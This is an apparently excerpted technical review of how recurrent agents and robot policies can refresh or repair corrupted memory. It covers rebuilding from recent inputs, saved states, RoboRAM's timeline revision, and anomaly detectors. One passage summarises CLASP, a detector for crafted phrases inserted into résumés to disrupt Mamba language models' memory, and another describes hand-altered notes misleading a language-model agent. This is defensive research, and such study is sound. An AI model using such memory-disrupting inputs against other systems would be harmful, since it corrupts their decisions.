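The assumption that every reset does the same amount of harm fits the Rubik's cube experiment fairly well, since the controller slowed down for a few flips and then recovered. It doesn't fit the DRAM results. If each reset had added its own harm, clearing the memory every 8 frames should have been far worse than clearing it every 128 frames.

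The assumption also fails when the task needs older facts. Suppose an episode lasts 2,000 steps, and a fact shown only at the start adds 0.1 to the reward at each step. A reset halfway through prevents an expected loss of about 50 from contamination, but the agent loses 20 while relearning and another 100 because the fact is gone. The reset therefore lowers the expected total reward, even though the episode is well over 1,265 steps long. In the T-Maze, the first reset in the corridor lowers the expected reward for the final turn from 4 to 1.95. A second reset doesn't lower it further because the cue is already gone, so no single value of c can describe both resets.

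## How can the state be refreshed without losing what matters?

A refresh is meant to remove only the harmful content of a hidden state, whereas a reset removes the useful content too. To do a refresh, the agent needs something besides the current hidden state, such as a record of earlier observations or a copy of an earlier state.

| Refresh | What the agent has to store | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
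| Start from zeros and rerun the last k observations | k observations | The agent loses facts older than k steps |
| Return to a saved state and rerun later inputs without the suspect ones | Saved states and the inputs since | The saved state may already contain the fault |
| Restore one protected part of the memory | A copy of that part | The protected part may be wrong or out of date |
| Move the memory to the point in the episode that matches the scene | One entry per step | The agent may pick the wrong point |

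### Rerunning recent observations

To rebuild a state from recent observations at step t, a program starts from zeros and applies the usual update to the last k inputs:

h̃ₜ₋ₖ = 0,  h̃ᵢ = f(h̃ᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for i = t − k + 1, …, t

The agent then continues from h̃ₜ. If the corrupt image is more than k steps old, it does not affect the new state. If it is among the last k inputs, the program has to leave it out, or it will contaminate the new state too.

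A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes about 12 kilobytes, so 50 of them need about 600 kilobytes, and the agent has to compute 50 updates before it can act on the new state. The larger problem is that the new state omits anything that happened before those images. When Park and colleagues rebuilt their robot's memory from eight frames, success fell by more than half.

### Stale states

Kapturowski and colleagues used a similar procedure in 2019 for a different problem. Their agent, R2D2, learns from stored segments of past episodes, and each segment needs a hidden state to start from. The agent can save the state it had at the time, but its weights, and therefore the update rule f, will have changed by the time it trains on the segment. The saved state is then *stale*, meaning that the same observations might now lead to a different state.

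*Burn-in* reduces this mismatch by first running the current network through the opening part of the segment, for example 40 steps, without learning from it. Training then uses only the remaining steps, which start from a more up-to-date state. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a standard set of 57 Atari games, although burn-in was only one part of its design.

Burn-in rebuilds a recurrent state by rerunning earlier inputs through the current network. This can repair a stale state, which was computed from good observations but with outdated weights. An agent whose weights no longer change has no stale states to repair. A contaminated state comes from a bad observation, even though the weights are current. If an unchanged network reruns the same inputs from the same starting state, it produces the same contaminated state, so burn-in can repair contamination only if the program also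 changes the starting state or leaves out the bad input.

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) includes a more complete rebuild. During training, the weights of Wang and colleagues' agent change between rounds of play, so its summary of earlier steps goes stale. Before each new round, the program rebuilds the memory in three steps:

1. It restores the summary with which every task begins.
2. It feeds in all the records since the task began, in groups of 32, and computes a new summary after each group.
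3. It reads the remaining records into the buffer that holds recent steps.

After 100 records, for example, the program computes three summaries from the first 96 and puts the last four in the buffer. This gives the agent the memory it would have had if it had used its current weights from the start. Nothing gets lost, but the program needs every record since the task began.

Wang and colleagues use this rebuild only in training. Once the weights are fixed, their agent's memory stays at 249.9 kilobytes however long it runs, an advantage it would lose if it also had to keep a full record. At ten steps per second, a day of 12-kilobyte images adds up to about 10 gigabytes. A program with such a record could repair contamination by leaving suspect observations out of the rebuild, but the researchers did not test this.

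### Returning to a saved state

An agent that saves copies of its hidden state can recover without rerunning the whole episode. Suppose it saves its state every 100 steps, receives a corrupt image at step 730 and detects the problem at step 760. It can load the copy from step 700 and rerun the inputs from steps 701 to 760, leaving out step 730. This takes 59 updates and preserves a cue from the first step, because the saved state already contains it.

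Copies of a recurrent state take up little space. The GRU that Wang and colleagues used for comparison has a state of 3.1 kilobytes, so saving a copy every 100 steps would take about 27 megabytes per day at ten steps per second. The agent also has to keep its recent inputs for at least as long as a fault can go unnoticed. If it keeps 200 steps of inputs and discovers a fault after 300, it can return to an older copy, but it can't reprocess all the inputs since then.

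Leaving out an input creates a smaller problem. An agent that tracks a cart by adding up velocities will be one step short if it skips a frame, because the cart kept moving. The rerun should therefore advance the state for the missing step, as Ordonez and colleagues' maze agent did using only its last action. It should also include the actions the agent took while its state was contaminated, because those actions changed the surroundings.

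*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) illustrates why the original records matter. It describes a language-model agent that keeps written notes and sometimes discards its conversation history to free up space. When the researchers altered the notes by hand partway through a task, the agent often noticed, because the conversation still contained the evidence. But when they altered a fact that the agent had written down before discarding the history, it never recovered. The study was qualitative and gives no failure rates, but the reason for the failures is fairly clear, since the agent had nothing left to check the notes against.

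### Restoring one protected part

Some memories contain one item that the agent cannot replace and many that it can. The robot policy Mem-0 stores its first image in a separate slot and keeps a window of 30 recent observations. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (September 2026) tested whether restoring only the first-image slot could repair a damaged memory.

The robot had to swap two identical blocks among three trays and then press a button. The researchers emptied its memory partway through the task, let it continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then restored the whole memory, only the first slot, or nothing.

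| Condition | Successes in 36 episodes |
|---|---|
| No fault | 26 |
| Fault, nothing restored | 6 |
| Fault, first slot restored | 20 |
| Fault, whole memory rebuilt | 20 |

After the fault, Mem-0 filled the first slot of its memory with an image from later in the episode, as if the episode had just begun. By the time of the repair, the window had refilled with new observations, so only the first slot was still wrong. Restoring that slot alone worked as well as restoring a backup of the whole memory, because both repairs produced exactly the same memory. The slot takes up 4,096 bytes, while the full backup takes up 126,976.

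Each repair recovered 14 of the 20 lost successes. The rest probably failed because the robot had already acted on the wrong memory and changed the scene. In the study's other repair test, the rebuild came at the next decision, and the robot recovered every lost success.

This memory is a bank of separate items, and the fault was a deletion rather than a strange image. A GRU's state has no such separate items, so restoring only some of its entries could produce a combination that never occurred in training. Li and colleagues found that a few combinations of entries held their agents' knowledge of a maze. A designer might be able to protect those combinations, but they did not test such a repair.

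Even a correct memory helps only if the policy uses it well. In the main part of the study, the researchers constructed 64 pairs of histories for the Put Back Block task. The two histories in each pair ended in the same input but required the robot to return the block to different places. Switching the memory changed the robot's action in every pair, but the robot chose the right place in only 73% of decisions. It was right for both histories and all three random seeds in only 20 of the 64 pairs.

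### Moving the memory to match the scene

Sometimes the memory was accurate but the world has since changed. If a person undoes a step a robot has finished, the robot's memory still shows that step as complete. RoboRAM, which Wang and colleagues presented in November 2026, treats such a change as a move to another point in the same episode.

RoboRAM stores one entry for each past step and predicts entries for the next few steps. Together these form a timeline. At each decision, it compares the positions of the objects with its own forecast. As long as the error is no larger than the errors that occurred in the training demonstrations, the memory stays as it is. If the error is larger, a small network called the *localizer* looks for the entry that matches the scene. There are then four possible responses:

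- **Keep:** the scene matches the current entry, so the robot carries on.
- **Rewind:** the scene matches an earlier entry, so the program deletes everything after it.
- **Fast-forward:** the scene matches a predicted entry, so the program adds the predictions up to that point.
- **Pause:** nothing matches, so the program sets the memory aside, and the robot acts from an empty one until the scene fits the old memory again.

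Wang and colleagues trained the localizer on artificial mismatches, which they made by combining the memory from one step of a demonstration with the object positions from another. The localizer therefore needs no demonstrations of people interfering.

The table compares three responses to the same detected change. It shows the percentage of 50 episodes in which the robot completed the task without grasping at an object that was no longer there.

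| Task and change | Keep the memory | Clear it | Revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put Back Block, step undone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Put Back Block, step completed by someone else | 56 | 8 | 100 |
| Rearrange Blocks, step undone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrange Blocks, step completed by someone else | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Pouring and cookies, last step undone | 0 | 0 | 48 |

Clearing the memory worked when the change returned the scene to the start of the task, where an empty memory is correct. In the last task, the robot pours twice and then puts cookies in a microwave. When someone takes the cookies out, only the memory records that the pouring is done. With an empty memory, the robot started over and ran out of time in 48 of 50 episodes.

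Across five RMBench tasks, RoboRAM succeeded in 90.0% of episodes after an undone step and 83.2% after a step that someone else had completed. The same underlying model without revision succeeded in 12.4% and 18.8%. Revision did no visible harm in undisturbed episodes, where RoboRAM succeeded 96.0% of the time and the model without revision 92.4%. On a real robot, RoboRAM recovered from 78.3% of one-step changes, and no other policy recovered from more than 8.3%.

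A recurrent agent could imitate rewinding by loading a saved state, but fast-forwarding would also require a model that predicts future states. RoboRAM also depends on accurate tracking, since an error in an object's position can move the memory to the wrong step. It was built for cases where a true record no longer matches the scene, so the results don't show whether it could repair a record that contains a false observation.

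### When the agent already knows

All of these repairs need a *trigger*, a rule for when to refresh the state. The simplest case is when another part of the system causes the disturbance and can report it.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated drone whose recurrent policy steers it past other aircraft. A safety system or remote pilot sometimes takes over temporarily. The policy's commands then have no effect, but its hidden state keeps updating on observations from manoeuvres it did not command.

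After these interruptions, facts about the flight were harder to read from the hidden state, and the risk of collision was higher. The results suggest that the altered state prolonged the problem by changing the drone's actions, which changed its path and therefore its next observations. This is closed-loop evidence that an unusual sequence of inputs can cause lasting harm, although the takeover also leaves the drone in a different place.

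Conrad and colleagues then designed three networks that receive information about the interruption. Compared with the standard recurrent policy, the best one had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions and 69% fewer mission failures caused by interruptions, and it performed just as well on uninterrupted flights. These networks did not have to detect the interruption themselves, whereas an agent that receives a corrupted image usually does have to detect the problem, because the image is not labelled as corrupted.

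### Detecting unusual inputs

Without such a label, an agent can look for observations that differ from what it expected. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) tests detectors that predict the next observation and raise an alarm when the prediction is wrong. It scores them partly on how long they take to react and how often they raise false alarms. Making a detector react faster usually makes it raise more false alarms.

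A common rule, called CUSUM, adds up the prediction errors e above an allowance d:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − d)

The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. Suppose the allowance is 1.5 and the threshold is 5. A lasting fault with an error of 2.5 adds 1 per step and triggers the alarm at the sixth step. A single image with an error of 7 triggers it at once. Raising the threshold to 10 would prevent many false alarms, but the lasting fault would not trigger the alarm until the eleventh step, and the single image would never trigger it.

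Other detectors look for patterns across time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces DEXTER, which computes hundreds of features from a series of observations and finds anomalies that earlier detectors missed. *DEEDEE* (2025) replaces those features with two statistics, so detection takes much less computation.

An unusual input is not always a reason to refresh the state. A new poster on the wall may be harmless. Other unusual inputs occur when the agent most needs its memory, such as the blank readings during a tracking failure in Fan and Obst's air-hockey task.

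### A detector for a recurrent agent

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tested a detector on DreamerV2, an agent with a recurrent model of its environment. At each step, DreamerV2 estimates the current situation z from its hidden state h and the new image x. The detector compares this estimate with three others, which the model makes from the hidden state alone, from an empty state h₀ alone, and from an empty state plus the image. It raises an alarm unless

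D(h) ≤ D(h₀) − D(h₀, x)

Each D is a *KL divergence*, which measures how far an estimate made from only the inputs in brackets is from the estimate made from all the inputs. D(h) is the agent's surprise at the image. The right-hand side measures how much the image helps a model that has no memory, and it serves as the threshold, so the designer does not have to choose one. Suppose the three values are normally 1, 12 and 3. Since 1 is less than 12 − 3 = 9, there is no alarm. If a strange image changes them to 10, 12 and 8, the alarm sounds because 10 is greater than 12 − 8 = 4.

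Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated control tasks, for example by making the cars in a road-crossing game invisible. They report that it outperformed an earlier detector designed for reinforcement learning. But they tested lasting changes in the environment, which they distinguished from one-off sensor errors. They intended the alarm as a reason to stop or retrain the agent, not to refresh its state.

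When memory and image don't match, it is also unclear which is wrong. If a corrupt frame has already distorted the hidden state, the next clean image will not match it, and a program that discarded the image for that reason would preserve the distortion.

### Detecting unusual hidden states

A detector can also use the activity inside a network. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes one that catches crafted phrases that disrupt the memory of Mamba language models. A separate Mamba model reads the text first, and a classifier made of many small decision trees examines the outputs of its internal layers for each token. The crafted phrases tend to cause sharp spikes in these outputs.

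Le Mercier and colleagues inserted 15 such phrases into copies of 2,483 résumés, and harmless phrases of similar form into others. When the detector had trained on the same phrases in other résumés, it found over 99% of the affected documents and raised few false alarms. It did nearly as well on new phrases that resembled the old ones. On the least familiar group of phrases, it missed about 17% of affected documents, and about 18% of its alarms were false. Typical mistakes involved semicolons, dashes, the pronoun "I" and words such as "System", which also occur in ordinary text.

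Those figures depend on how common the attacks are, and a third of the test documents contained one. Based on the published results, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the unaffected documents under the easiest conditions. If one document in 1,000 contained an attack, that rate would produce about four false alarms for every actual attack. For an agent that makes thousands of decisions, even an accurate detector could trigger many unnecessary refreshes.

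The researchers tested CLASP on text, not on agents. It is meant to stop a bad input before another model reads it, not to repair a state afterwards. Detectors of this kind also depend on the contaminated state looking unusual, but the study of maze and running agents found that a wrong hidden state can resemble a familiar one.

### Comparing two states

Another possible trigger is a difference between the action the agent chooses from its normal state and the one it would choose from a state rebuilt from only the last k observations. Something older than k steps must be responsible for the difference. In a game where the current frame shows everything, that is a good sign of contamination.

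In a task that requires memory, a healthy agent's state will also disagree with the rebuilt one. Halfway along the T-Maze corridor, the normal state contains the cue and the rebuilt one does not. In Park and colleagues' comparison, when only one of the two memories led to success, it was nearly always the full one. An agent that switched to the rebuilt state whenever the two disagreed would therefore usually have made things worse.

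A more precise comparison leaves out only the suspect frame. The program returns to a saved state, reruns the later inputs with and without that frame, and checks whether the agent would now act differently. If the action stays the same, there is little reason to refresh the state. If it changes, the frame influenced the action, but the program still has to determine whether that influence is a mistake.

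### A strange observation that is true

This decision is hardest when the observation is both unfamiliar and important. In the earlier example, a robot sees a person swap the two pads. If a camera fault would produce such an image in one episode out of 1,000, and a real swap in one out of 10,000, then after the first image a fault is 10 times as likely as a swap. A program that always follows the odds would discard the image.

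Later frames can reverse that judgement. If a fault has a 10% chance of continuing into the next frame, while a real swap remains visible, each further frame that shows the change multiplies the odds of a real swap by 10. Odds of 10 to 1 against a swap become even after one more such frame and 10 to 1 in favour after two. So it can be better to wait before deleting anything. To keep both options available in the meantime, the agent could maintain two hidden states, one that includes the suspect frames and one that leaves them out. This roughly doubles the computation needed to update the memory.

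Waiting doesn't help if the evidence soon disappears. Once the person's hand has gone, no later image shows that the two identical empty pads have changed places. If the program has removed the frames of the swap or kept false frames, the robot will confidently return the block to the wrong position.

The right choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Even if the odds are 10 to 1 that an image is the result of a fault, the robot should act on it if ignoring a true image would be more than ten times as harmful as acting on a false one. An image of a hand in the path of the arm may well meet that condition.

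RoboRAM avoids part of this problem because it covers only changes that move the scene to a point on the task's timeline that the robot has already seen or can predict. Its pause preserves the old memory, so a false alarm doesn't have to erase anything. But if the changed scene matches no point on the timeline, it may never fit the old memory again, and the robot has to continue without that memory.
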